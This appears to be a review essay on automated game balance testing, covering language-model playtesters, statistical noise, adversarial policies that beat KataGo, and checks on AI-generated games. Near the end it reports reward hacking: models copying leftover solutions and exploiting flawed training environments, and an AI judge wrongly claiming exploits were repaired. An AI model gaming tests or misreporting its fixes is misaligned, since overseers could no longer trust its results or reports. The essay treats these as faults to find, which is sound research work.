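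Rulesets tuned for two equal players stayed better balanced when the players' strength changed. The ruleset tuned for two weak players gave a 55:45 split of wins between two strong ones, and the ruleset tuned for two strong players gave 53:47 between two weak ones. Rulesets also stayed fairly balanced when different language models, including two of Google's Gemini models, played both sides, with the Empire winning between 45 and 53 percent of games.

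That agreement may come partly from the instructions. Before each turn, the program gives the model a suggested action for each unit, under the heading "COPY THESE EXACT ACTIONS". Models that follow the same suggestions will tend to play alike, even if they would have played differently on their own. Repeating the tests without the suggestions would show how much of the balance depends on them.

Four of the researchers also played 60 games against one another under a ruleset tuned for two strong models, and the Empire won 32. This is encouraging but imprecise, since the 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 41 to 65 percent. Because only these four researchers played, and each played many games, the results may reflect their own habits.

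Three of the authors then played 120 games against the models. They won 55 of 60 against the weaker model and 48 of 60 against the stronger one. The Empire won 45 percent of the games in the first set and 43 percent in the second. *RuleSmith* counts this as further evidence that the rules are balanced for people, but an even split was likely anyway, because the humans won most games and each person played both sides equally often. If the humans had won every game, the Empire would have won exactly half, even if one side was clearly easier to play.

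### How an optimiser fits noise

In another run, the researchers changed how the program chose its next ruleset. The program found a ruleset with a loss of exactly zero during tuning, but the Empire won 57.7 percent of 300 new games played under that ruleset.

An unbalanced ruleset can easily look perfectly balanced over a small number of games. If the Empire's true win rate is p, the chance of an 8:8 split in 16 games is 12,870 × p⁸ × (1 − p)⁸, where 12,870 is the number of possible orders of eight wins and eight losses.

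| True win rate | Chance of 8:8 in 16 games | Chance of 32:32 in 64 games |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.6% | 9.9% |
| 57.7% | 16.2% | 4.6% |
| 70% | 4.9% | 0.04% |

An 8:8 result is therefore almost as likely at a win rate of 57.7 percent as at 50 percent. *RuleSmith* does not report how many games were played with the zero-loss ruleset during tuning, but the minimum was 16.

Trying many rulesets makes the problem worse. If the program tests ten rulesets that all have a true win rate of 57.7 percent, the chance that at least one of them splits 8:8 is about 83 percent. The program then picks that ruleset, although its even split was due to chance. *RuleSmith* also settles ties in favour of the earliest ruleset, so a later one that splits 32:32 could not replace an earlier one that splits 8:8, although 32:32 is better evidence of balance.

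Playing more games with each ruleset reduces the risk. When the researchers played a fixed 16, 32 or 64 games per ruleset, the Empire won 34, 61 and 48 percent of fresh games under the final rulesets, respectively. But each result came from a single run, and a different search method reached 48 percent with only 16 games per ruleset.

The more dependable protection is a held-out evaluation, which tests the ruleset on fresh games that weren't used to choose it. The researchers caught the misleading zero this way. A designer who tests ten finalists on fresh games and keeps the best has used those games to choose it, so the winner needs another test on new games.

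Exact ties cause a similar problem in the work on levels, which counts a level as balanced when both players win equally often. If every game has a winner and the games are independent, a level that one player wins 60 percent of the time will still split 7:7 in about 16 percent of 14-game tests, while a perfectly fair level will miss that split in 79 percent. Rupp and colleagues suggest accepting a range of win rates instead. The program would then reject fewer fair levels, but it would also accept more uneven ones unless it played more games.

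### Six ways to score the same game

Noise matters much less when games are quick to simulate. *Turn-Based Combat Arena* (Vasyuta, Malitskyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple war game that can run 55,000 random battles a second on one computer. Two teams of eight fight on a grid, with five types of unit: light infantry, heavy infantry, cavalry, archers and artillery. The researchers fixed each type's speed and range and let an evolutionary search adjust its attack and defence, ten numbers in all. The search tested each ruleset in 10,000 battles.

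They ran the search with six different loss functions and got six different rulesets. The table compares three of them. It shows the lowest and highest survival rates among the five types, and the lowest and highest average number of any one type in the winning team at the start of the battle. With random teams of eight, that average should be 1.6 for every type if all five are equally useful.

| What the search tried to equalise | Survival rates | Average number in winning team |
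|---|---|---|
| Kills and losses when each team has only one type | 3.4–48.2% | 1.32–1.84 |
| Survival rates | 27.6–39.9% | 1.28–1.98 |
| Average number in winning team | 4.3–41.4% | 1.59–1.61 |

The search could not make all five types survive equally often, even when that was its only goal. Artillery can fire from far away, while infantry and cavalry have to get close to the enemy. Trying to even out survival also made the types less equally useful, with light infantry much more common in winning teams than archers.

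Vasyuta and colleagues prefer the loss in the last row. A loss based on partly random teams gave similar results but required an assumption about how to make up those teams. Under the ruleset in the last row, light infantry contribute as much to victory as artillery, but only 4.3 percent of them survive, compared with 41.4 percent of artillery. A player who has to carry surviving units into the next battle would still want artillery. The best loss therefore depends on how people will play the game.

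Some plausible measures of balance are misleading. The researchers expected balanced battles to vary little in length and leave few survivors, but found that battles could also fit this description when archers and artillery were far too strong, because one side quickly destroyed the other. They therefore use these two measures only as warning signs.

The results also depend on the one scripted agent that controlled every unit during tuning. It attacks the nearest enemy if it can and otherwise moves to where it can attack next. For example, it never deliberately keeps archers behind heavy infantry. If people learn to do that, archers may be stronger than they appeared in the simulated battles.

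### Searching for rules that break the balance

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to use such methods to create imbalance. In *Gamebreaker*, a call for proposals offering up to $1 million per project, it asked teams to find which parts of a video game determine its balance and then recommend the smallest changes that would upset it. Game studios want even contests, but DARPA explained that military strategists look for technologies that give their own side the greatest advantage.

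DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) names the nine teams the agency selected. Each team proposed two games, so that it could take what worked on the first and test it on the second. Five teams chose *StarCraft II*, a real-time game in which players build armies and fight. The programme's manager, Dan Javorsek, hoped that the methods would later help "create imbalance in DoD simulated war games".

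Making a game as unbalanced as possible is easy if any change is allowed. In *CivMini*, the Empire won every game under a ruleset that gave the Nomads very low damage. DARPA therefore asked for the smallest changes that would work. To guard against absurd solutions, it also planned to give the teams its own changes and have them predict the effects.

Mukai and colleagues propose a balance test that is closely related to searching for the smallest damaging change. It looks for settings at the edge of an acceptable range of win rates, and the distance from the current ruleset to the nearest such setting is the smallest change that breaks the balance. They also describe "cliffs", where a slight adjustment moves the win rate sharply. A team trying to break the game would look for the cliffs that a designer would want to avoid.

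DARPA lists Gamebreaker as complete, but its programme page gives no results. Papers by members of two Gamebreaker teams are mostly about restoring balance. In *Toward Automated Game Balance*, DeLaurentis, Panchal and colleagues (2021) started with an unbalanced version of *microRTS*, a small strategy game made for AI research. They trained a neural network to predict the winner, measured which features most affected its predictions, and changed those features to make the game more even. In a related paper, Mall, Dachowicz and colleagues (2021) had identical agents play *microRTS* from unequal starting positions to study the design of military missions.

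Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues (2021), in *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning*, studied a small *StarCraft II* battle between two kinds of unit, Marines and Roaches. They varied the health and attack strength of both kinds by up to 50 percent, recorded 6,010 battles and trained a model to predict how a battle would develop. They then used the model to find settings that kept the share of starting health each side had left as close to equal as possible during part of the battle. Many combinations of the four settings balanced the game, so a designer can choose among them for other reasons.

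The Marines' attack strength had by far the largest effect on the result, so it is the obvious number to change to unbalance the game, although the researchers used it only to restore balance. Unlike Google with *Chimera*, they did not retrain their agents when the rules changed, so their model may miss tactics that a stronger attack would make worthwhile.

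## What testing agents miss

Agents retrained after a rule change can look for new tactics but may not find them. In self-play, an agent learns only from positions that its own play leads to. Suppose that in the war game with archers, knights and pikemen, a player can win by sending a few knights around the edge of the map to capture the enemy's undefended castle, but nobody has noticed. An agent that sends knights to the edge but doesn't go on to the castle has fewer troops in the main battle and usually loses, so training makes it send knights there less often. Its opponent is a copy of itself, so it never faces a raid and never learns to guard the castle. Each copy wins half its games, so the game looks balanced until a person tries the raid.

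In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge on an equilibrium, which no such plan could beat. Real training can't reach one in complex games because they have far too many possible positions. Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷².

### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, which learned through self-play, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo can also search possible continuations before it moves. With enough search, it is much stronger than any human.

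The researchers trained another program, the attacker, against fixed copies of KataGo:

1. The attacker started with a random network and played an early, weak version of KataGo.
2. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.
3. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An agent in self-play assumes that the opponent thinks as it does.
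4. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a later version of KataGo, and eventually to versions that searched more.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules of computer Go give no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even stones that human players would agree to remove. The attacker left stones in KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

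A second attacker, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, lures the program into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99 percent. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late.

This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

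The attacker is so bad at Go that human amateurs can beat it, but people can copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against KataGo and four other strong Go programs.

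### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This method, called adversarial training, exposes KataGo to positions that self-play would otherwise rarely reach.

The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired KataGo, using about half as much computing as its original training had taken, and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) continues the contest with later versions:

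| KataGo version | Ring attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The 2024 study also trained an attacker with a different trick, which is to get KataGo to place a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and a newer ring attack to its training, but the next ring attacker still won more than half its games.

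The repairs did make KataGo harder to attack. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker needed more computing for each gain in win rate against the repaired KataGo than against the original, so enough adversarial training might eventually make an attack impractical. The published tests end with the May 2024 network, and it is not clear whether KataGo's later training has removed the weakness.

### Exploitable at superhuman strength

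These results give a minimum for KataGo's exploitability. If a win scores +1, a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. An opponent who wins 97.3 percent of games averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, when it searched 4,096 positions per move. The player who chose rock half the time had an exploitability of 0.25.

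KataGo beats professional Go players, a program specialised in attacking KataGo beats it, and amateurs beat that program. This circle qualifies the finding by Czarnecki and colleagues that circles of counters mostly disappear among the strongest agents. Their study relied mostly on ordinary search programs, which were unlikely to include an opponent this specialised.

Ordinary players can beat the ring attacker, so the attack exposes a fault in KataGo's play rather than an imbalance in Go, and changing the rules would be a mistake. KataGo's games against itself could not have shown whether the fault was in KataGo or in Go, which is worrying for designers. Even if the ring attack had been unbeatable, those games could have looked just as even, because neither side would have used it.

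### Copying 213 players in Aion

Agents that play too well can also mislead a designer. The character that wins most often when a near-perfect agent plays it may be too difficult for most players to use. Pfau, Liapis and colleagues, in *Dungeons & Replicants*, tried to avoid this problem by modelling 213 individual players of *Aion*, an online role-playing game with ten character classes.

They recorded these experienced players for six months in a dungeon where each fought one opponent at a time. For each player, a neural network learned to predict the next skill, such as an attack or a healing spell, from the state of the fight and the previous skill. To play, the program ruled out unavailable skills and picked from the rest at random, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The top prediction matched the player's real choice 61 percent of the time, and the real choice was among the top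 five 75 percent of the time.

Separate models preserve differences between players that a single model would average out. If half the players of a class open by healing and half by attacking, one model of the whole class will switch between the two at random, although none of the players do that.

The models first fought 100 computer-controlled opponents with increasing attack strength and health. Each model's score combined whether it won, how quickly, how much health it had left and how much damage it did. Spiritmasters, Gunners and Bards did better than most classes, while Chanters and Templars did worse than almost all the others. The individual models' scores differed significantly from those of a single model per class, and much more from those of an agent that chose skills at random.

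The researchers then had every model fight every other, 22,578 pairings in all. The magic classes beat the close-combat classes, the close-combat classes beat Rangers, and Rangers beat the magic classes. Pfau and colleagues think *Aion*'s developers probably intended this cycle. Chanters lost to most classes, but their main role is to support other players, so duels are a poor test of their usefulness.

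Finally, the researchers calculated new attack and health values for each class's computer-controlled opponents. With these values, the differences between the classes were no longer statistically significant.

An important weakness of the method is that each model combines a class with the person who chose it. More data of the same kind would not fix this. If better players tend to choose Gunners, of whom the data included only ten, Gunners will score well even if the class is no stronger than the others. Recording the same people playing several classes would help separate the effect of the class from that of the player.

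The fights between players are also less realistic than they look. The models were trained only on fights against their own class, so a Ranger's model fought a Templar as if the Templar were another Ranger. Because the models repeat recorded behaviour, they would not use a skill more often after a patch made it stronger.

Pfau and colleagues showed that models of individual players give different results from cruder agents. They did not compare these models with an agent trained to play as well as possible, so their study does not show that the models predict the real game's balance better than a strong agent would.

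### How hard is Slay the Spire?

*Slay the Spire* and its 2026 sequel show how much measured difficulty can depend on the tester. In these card games, one player fights a long series of battles and adds cards to a deck along the way. Each attempt, or run, ends when the player dies or beats the final boss.

Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, trained agents for the sequel and compared them with other players. Another developer, 8e9f, in *Amber Eye*, trained an agent for the original game that won 90 of 100 runs on the hardest setting. The table gives win rates on the hardest setting of each game:

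| Player | *Slay the Spire* | *Slay the Spire 2* |
|---|---|---|
| Best language models | up to 20% | up to 35% |
| People who upload their runs | no figure | 11–20% |
| Top human players | at least 80% | at least 80% |
| Agents trained for the game | 90% | 62–77% |

The comparison is rough because the results for the sequel come from several versions of the game and Amber Eye played only one character. But the differences are large enough to matter. A studio that wanted typical players to win half their runs would conclude from uploaded runs that the sequel was too hard, and from the trained agents' results that it was too easy.

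Language models are a possible compromise, since they need no special training and play at a more ordinary level. *SpireBench* (Lowe and Keemink, October 2026) tested 20 of them on the hardest setting of the original game. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, the leading models matched the average human player but remained far behind experts. Fujiwara (2026), in a Japanese news report on what is very likely the same study, says the models struggled in the second half of the game and died because they played too safely.

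A model can win about as often as a person but lose for different reasons. If it plays too cautiously early on and reaches the later fights with a weak deck, a designer may conclude that those fights are too hard. Testers should compare where and how models and people lose, as well as their overall win rates.

Language models are also improving quickly. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Simon Chen, 2026) reports that they could barely beat the game a few months earlier, but that the best now win more than 90 percent of runs on the easiest setting. If a studio switches to a newer model between two patches, its game could therefore seem easier even though no rule has changed. Testing both patches with the same model avoids this problem.

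An agent that plays poorly can still be useful for comparing levels. Xiao and Yang tested this with language models playing *Wordle* and *Slay the Spire* in *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers* (2024). The models played worse than the average person, but their performance correlated with how difficult people said the challenges were. This supports using a model to judge which of two fights is harder, but not to predict how many people will lose.

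It is less clear whether language models can find strategies that take people many games to discover. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly but showed little sign of learning from experience. They also tried too few of the available decks. More recent models do better, and the leading ones score above the median human on average in later results from Epoch AI. That is evidence of stronger play, but a tester also has to try strategies that don't look promising at first.

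### When a strong agent ignores a good strategy

Agents trained for one game can also neglect good strategies. In *Slay the Spire 2*, a character called the Silent can win with decks based on poison or on small knives called shivs. Chen and colleagues trained an agent to play the Silent, and it almost stopped building shiv decks as training went on. They think the agent learned to win one way, and the alternatives then looked worse because it played them badly.

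The researchers trained another agent to play the Silent. Half of its training data came from playing on from situations that human players had reached. The program reconstructed these situations from uploaded runs, at first only from comfortable wins. The agent also practised more often with cards it had rarely used. Once it was strong, the researchers removed the human data and continued training.

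The new agent used both poison and shivs, taking two important shiv cards about 30 percent of the time. It won 72.7 percent of its runs, compared with 71.3 percent for the agent that neglected shivs. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the similar win rates suggest that shiv decks were not a bad choice. A designer who had used only the first agent might have made shivs stronger for no good reason, much as Supercell's bots could have made its invisibility gear look weak.

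Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The extra practice with neglected cards might also have produced the variety without the human data. A studio could test this before a game has any players by giving an agent only the extra practice.

The point at which an agent loses can also be misleading. Between 47 and 68 percent of the agents' losses, depending on the character, came in the last two boss fights. Chen and colleagues replayed 241 runs that one agent had lost there, starting just before those fights and redrawing the random events. The same agent won 41 percent of them. A program that could see the coming events won 79 percent, so most of the decks were capable of winning. No real player can see the future, so 79 percent is not a realistic target, but the experiment shows that a cluster of losses does not prove that a boss is unbeatable or that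 the decks were bad.

### What each kind of tester can reveal

Suppose a character in a fighting game has a powerful but difficult move. The 5 percent of players who master it win 60 percent of their matches with the character, and everyone else wins 40 percent. Testing with a near-perfect agent would make the character look too strong, while testing with models of typical players would make it look too weak, as would the overall average of 41 percent.

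Both results are correct for the players they represent. If the studio strengthened the character until its average win rate reached 50 percent, and this helped everyone equally, experts would win 69 percent of the time. Weakening the difficult move and strengthening the basic ones would work better, but the studio would need both kinds of tester to see why.

Agents built to play in different styles also show whether more than one way of playing can succeed. The shiv agent tested this for the Silent, and the series of agents for *NHL 26* tested it for ways to beat the goalie. These agents can't show how many customers will choose each style.

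| Tester | Most useful for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Strong self-play agent | Comparing options in skilled play | Plans that neither side tries |
| Agent trained to beat a particular opponent | Finding that opponent's weaknesses | Other weaknesses, once one attack works |
| Models of individual players | Estimating results under current habits | New strategies and reactions to rule changes |
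| Deliberately varied agents | Checking whether several styles can win | How popular each style will be |
| Language models | Quick comparisons of difficulty | Strategies that need long practice |
| Human testers | Judging whether play is fair and enjoyable | Rare exploits |

### Mixing testers, training attackers and asking people

Adding more agents won't do much to fix blind spots if all of them learned in similar ways. Wang and colleagues found that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two Go programs from other developers, had the same weakness to rings as KataGo. They suggest that training against a varied population of agents may produce players that are harder to exploit than self-play does, but they did not test this.

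An attacker trained to beat KataGo won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo without further training. These low win rates understated the weakness that the three programs shared, because people who understood the attack could adapt it and beat both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. A studio that tests a new agent with an old attacker should therefore retrain the attacker before concluding that the agent is safe.

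The strongest evidence supports training attackers. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their attackers did. Training the second attacker took 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, though the first took almost none by comparison. One attack is not enough, since the ring strategy appeared only after the researchers had blocked the passing trick.

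An attacker needs an opponent to study, so the method works best for competitive games. For a single-player game like *Slay the Spire*, a studio could instead train a series of agents, as Electronic Arts did for *NHL 26*.

Human tests are still necessary, but a small group can easily miss a rare exploit. If one player in a thousand would discover it, a test with 50 people has about a 5 percent chance of including such a player. After release, about a thousand in a million players would discover it, and any of them could teach it to everyone else with one video. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier research which found that balance problems usually become apparent only after many months of play.

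Judging a game takes experience as well as numbers. A researcher at METR (2026) re-examined an AI-built version of *Slay the Spire* more closely and found moderate problems that had not been obvious when first scoring it. Most might take a while to surface or need an experienced player to notice them.

People are much better at using an exploit once they have seen it, as Pelrine showed by learning the ring strategy from the attacker's games. A studio can therefore let agents search for winning plans and then give recordings of the best ones to experienced players. Some players should try to copy each plan while others try to beat it. If the first group can copy a plan but the second still can't beat it after serious practice, the designer has good reason to change the rules.

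## Testing games and levels designed by AI

Asking experienced players to practise against a suspicious strategy is practical for a game that a studio has spent years making, but AI systems now produce games far faster than anyone can learn them. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules and code of 1,000 two-player games for $1,162. If a person needed ten hours to learn each game well enough to judge its balance, checking them all would take about five years of full-time work.

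### What researchers check

Verma and colleagues used automatic filters instead. They removed games that crashed or ran past 100 moves. They then trained agents on the rest and kept the 126 games in which one saved version of the agent could beat another in more than 80 percent of matches.

None of these filters tests for a dominating option, and at least one of the 126 games has one. In *Isolation*, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one that is already taken. A player who leaves the opponent without a legal move wins. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then answering every move with its mirror image, which is always legal. This may not matter in a collection meant for testing how well language models reason, but people who knew this strategy would have no reason to play.

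Random play does not reveal the problem. If both players choose squares at random, the second player wins about 70 percent of games. On a line of five squares, the second player wins 53 percent of random games, which looks fair, but the first player can still force a win.

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, use random play to filter card games that a program assembles from adjustable parts. They reject a game if one seat wins more than 65 percent of the decided deals, or if part of the rules can never take effect. Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed. This filter discards broken games with little computation, but the five-square version of *Isolation* would pass the fairness test.

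A test of "balance" can also cover less than the word suggests. *Ludax* (2025), which describes a system for simulating board games, defines balance as the largest gap in win rate between the players. By this measure, a game could get a perfect score even if both sides have to use the same strategy.

*Mortar* (Nasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to invent game mechanics and then builds games from them. To test whether a game rewards skill, the system gives it to five players: three search programs of different strengths, one program that moves at random and one that does nothing. The score is the number of pairs of players that finish in the expected order minus the number that do not, divided by the total of ten pairs. *AllyCraft* scored 0.8, with nine pairs in the expected order and one not. *TreasureHunt* scored 0.4. Nasir and colleagues link its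 lower score to a single best path, which makes the game pointless to replay once a player has found it.

This is closer to a test for degenerate play, but it could easily miss a game that has only one winning path. If the strongest program finds that path most often and the weakest never do, the players still finish in the expected order and the game scores well.

For whole 3D games, researchers mostly ask whether the game works and whether people like it, but *RTSGameBench* (2026) also has people rate the balance of generated strategy games. It warns that one playthrough may never reach some intended events, such as victory or defeat, because they happen only in particular situations.

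*AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with human opinion. AI systems built small browser games modelled on commercial ones, and 63 people rated 979 playable versions. An AI agent also tested each version against a 41-item checklist. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.174 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Among the 715 versions that scored at least 80 out of 100 on the checklist, the correlation was 0.025. The checklist could identify broken games, but it was almost useless for predicting which working games people would prefer.

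The human ratings don't test balance either. Raters played for a median of 73 seconds per session, which is rarely long enough to discover that one weapon makes the others pointless.

### A playtester that settles into a routine

*PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026) comes closest to testing for dominating options. An agent plays a game ten times, for up to a minute each, using only the screen and the normal controls. It remembers its earlier attempts and writes a report after each one. A second agent reads the reports and revises the game, and the cycle runs three times.

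In *Drone Delivery*, the player quickly settled on one clean route. The designer agent added wind at high altitude, but the player found a new routine in the calm air along the streets. The designer agent then limited the calm air to small areas behind buildings. In the last round, it let the drone carry its momentum into the wind and added bonuses for saving battery power and avoiding damage. Players now had to decide where to build up speed and when to cross an exposed gap.

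Cheng then tested ten games in fresh runs, with players of three strengths. The main measure was learning gain, which is how much the average score rose from the first three attempts to the last three, as a percentage of the best score in that version of the game:

| Player strength | Original games | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| Medium | 17.5 | 31.5 |
| High | 12.4 | 34.3 |

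The revisions helped stronger players most, but in *Robotic Arm* they reduced the learning gain of medium players from 48.4 to 16.1. The agent had already found a reliable way to move cans, and the revisions made success harder to repeat without making practice more rewarding.

A high learning gain also does not prove that a game has several good strategies. Players can improve steadily by learning the only strategy that works. The reports about safe, repeatable routes are better evidence of degenerate play than the score, because they describe what the player did. Cheng assumes that people would learn these games in much the same way as the agents.

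### Unwritten intentions and shared blind spots

A human designer can usually say whether a surprising strategy is welcome, but for an AI-designed game, nobody may have decided this. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the main instruction is to make a "high-quality, original" game in a given genre with the core mechanics of a named commercial game. It doesn't specify which strategies should work, so a tester who finds that ramming other cars wins every race can't tell from the instruction whether this is a fault.

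The best remedy is to write down the design intentions before testing. Cheng's designer agent does part of this by predicting, before each revision, how beginners, intermediate players and experts will do, and later comparing its predictions with new reports. Its targets are for beginners to reach 10 to 30 percent of an expert's result and intermediate players 50 to 70 percent. A fuller statement would also list the strategies that should be worth using and anything that should never happen, such as a win on the first turn.

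Another problem arises when one model both designs and tests a game, because it may miss the same strategies when playing as it did when writing the rules. In Yin, Cheng and colleagues' *AutoUE* (2026), the language model Qwen-Plus both generated 20 games and judged them, giving an average score of 8.68 out of 10. Yin and colleagues do not measure how much using the same model affected the score. Cheng also used versions of GPT-6.1 for every role.

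The study by Zhou and colleagues gives some evidence that AI judges don't simply favour their own games. GPT-6 Astra ran the study's checklist and also built some of the games. On the easy and medium tasks, it gave its own games lower average scores than Opus 5.5's, although people preferred Astra's. But an impartial judge can still miss the same exploit as the designer. KataGo shared a weakness with other Go programs, which suggests that even a tester from another developer may miss the same exploits. Researchers could measure this problem by planting exploits in games and comparing how many each model finds in its own games and in other models' games.

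### Counting the combinations

Cards and rules that are harmless separately can be far too strong together. Suppose a card game contains these three cards:

- Whenever you discard a card, gain 1 energy.
- Pay 1 energy to draw a card. You may do this any number of times.
- Whenever you draw a card, you may discard a card.

With all three in play, a player can spend 1 energy, draw a card, discard one and get the energy back, repeating this until they hold the best cards in the deck. The loop works only with all three, so testing every pair would not find it.

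The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of cards. A set of 200 cards has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs and 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 triples. The table shows the cost of playing 1,000 games for each, at one second per game on one processor:

| What is tested | Combinations | Games | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cards | 200 | 200,000 | 2.3 days |
| Pairs | 19,900 | 19.9 million | 230 days |
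| Triples | 1,313,400 | 1.3 billion | 42 years |

A studio with 1,000 processors could test all the pairs in about six hours and all the triples in about 15 days. If an AI system then added one more card, the studio would need to test 200 new pairs and 19,900 new triples, even if it had checked every earlier card thoroughly.

Many combinations have no special effect, so a program that could pick out the important ones would save most of this work. In *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs*, Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025) labelled all 5,625 ordered pairs of 75 cards from *Slay the Spire*, including each card paired with itself. The cards strengthened each other in 16.8 percent of the pairs and interfered with each other in 2.2 percent.

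The researchers then asked language models to identify these pairs from the card descriptions alone. GPT-4o found 71 percent of the pairs whose cards strengthened each other, and 59 percent of the pairs it flagged were correct. A tester who simulated only the flagged pairs would have run about a fifth of the tests but missed about 275 of the 947 useful combinations. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones probably do better, but a missed combination still matters because the tester never simulates it.

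People also misjudge combinations. In *Deceptive Game Design?* (2025), players rated cards that a language model had written for *Magic: The Gathering*. Some cards had abilities that seemed to work together but could not under the game's rules. One participant apparently missed this and thought the combination would be too strong.

### Generators trained against solvers

A program, called the generator, can also learn to design levels from how well another agent, called the solver, plays them. The reward is difficult to choose because the generator will learn to build impossible levels if it is rewarded when the solver fails, and trivial ones if it is rewarded when the solver succeeds.

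In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (2021), Gisslén and colleagues at Electronic Arts trained a generator and a solver together on platform and racing levels. The generator's reward depended on the solver's performance and encouraged levels that were challenging but possible. An extra input let designers ask for easier or harder levels. A successful run by the solver also proved that a level could be finished.

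Dennis, Jaques and colleagues used a different reward in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They trained two solvers, a learner and a rival. The generator's reward is the rival's score minus the learner's, which serves as an estimate of regret, meaning how much better the learner could have done. If success scores 1 and failure 0, average results might look like this:

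| Level | Rival | Learner | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard but possible | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The generator gains nothing from impossible or trivial levels. As the learner improves, the generator has to find new levels that the rival handles better than the learner does. Similarly, the filter used by Verma and colleagues keeps games in which one agent clearly beats another.

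This reward does not prevent exploits and may encourage them. If the rival discovers that it can walk through a certain kind of wall before the learner does, levels with that wall will produce high regret, and the generator will build more of them. A designer could find such faults by inspecting the levels with the highest regret. Without that check, the learner would probably pick up the exploit too.

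In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues showed that the estimates of regret used to choose levels were often poor. The estimates tended to follow the agent's success rate instead, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The researchers got better results in several settings with a simpler score, p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving a level. The score is 0 for a level the agent always or never solves and highest, at 0.25, for one it solves half the time. Researchers can use it to choose useful practice levels, but it doesn't measure whether the agent solves them in the intended way.

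### When an exploit becomes a habit

An exploit in a game for people spoils matches until the studio fixes it, but an agent in training may keep the behaviour it learned from an exploit even after developers fix the environment.

Flaws are common in AI-written environments. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 generated websites meant for training agents in tasks such as shopping and booking. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, including broken links and contradictory data, and an agent could complete only 48.6 percent of the tasks. Automatic checks and repairs raised this to 94.8 percent. Agents trained on the repaired sites performed better, including on three established tests that used other websites.

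An impossible task wastes training or teaches an agent to avoid something that should have worked. A task that rewards a wrong answer may be worse. Most studies of such flawed tasks concern programming, but the effect on training should be the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the task.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found finished solutions left in their environments and copied them, during training and in later evaluations. The researchers removed the leftover material and protected the test files. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), an AI judge and human auditors found exploits in 409 environments, or 22 percent of the tasks they audited. Some tasks had several exploits, so blocking one could leave others open.

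AI judges can also be wrong about whether a repair worked. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with the results of running the tests. The judge found 61 times that a new test blocked an exploit, and 30 of those verdicts were wrong. It reported that seven faulty tasks had been repaired, but only one had. The paper also cites earlier research in which models that learned to exploit their programming tasks later misbehaved more widely.

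Developers should look for faults before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by fuzzing the program that assigns rewards, which means giving it many unusual inputs to see whether it accepts a wrong answer.

### A sequence of tests

No single test covers all these problems, but several can be combined, with the cheapest first. The sequence below is an inference from separate studies, and so are some of its steps:

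| Step | What it catches | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit combined effects | Extreme totals and endless loops | Inference |
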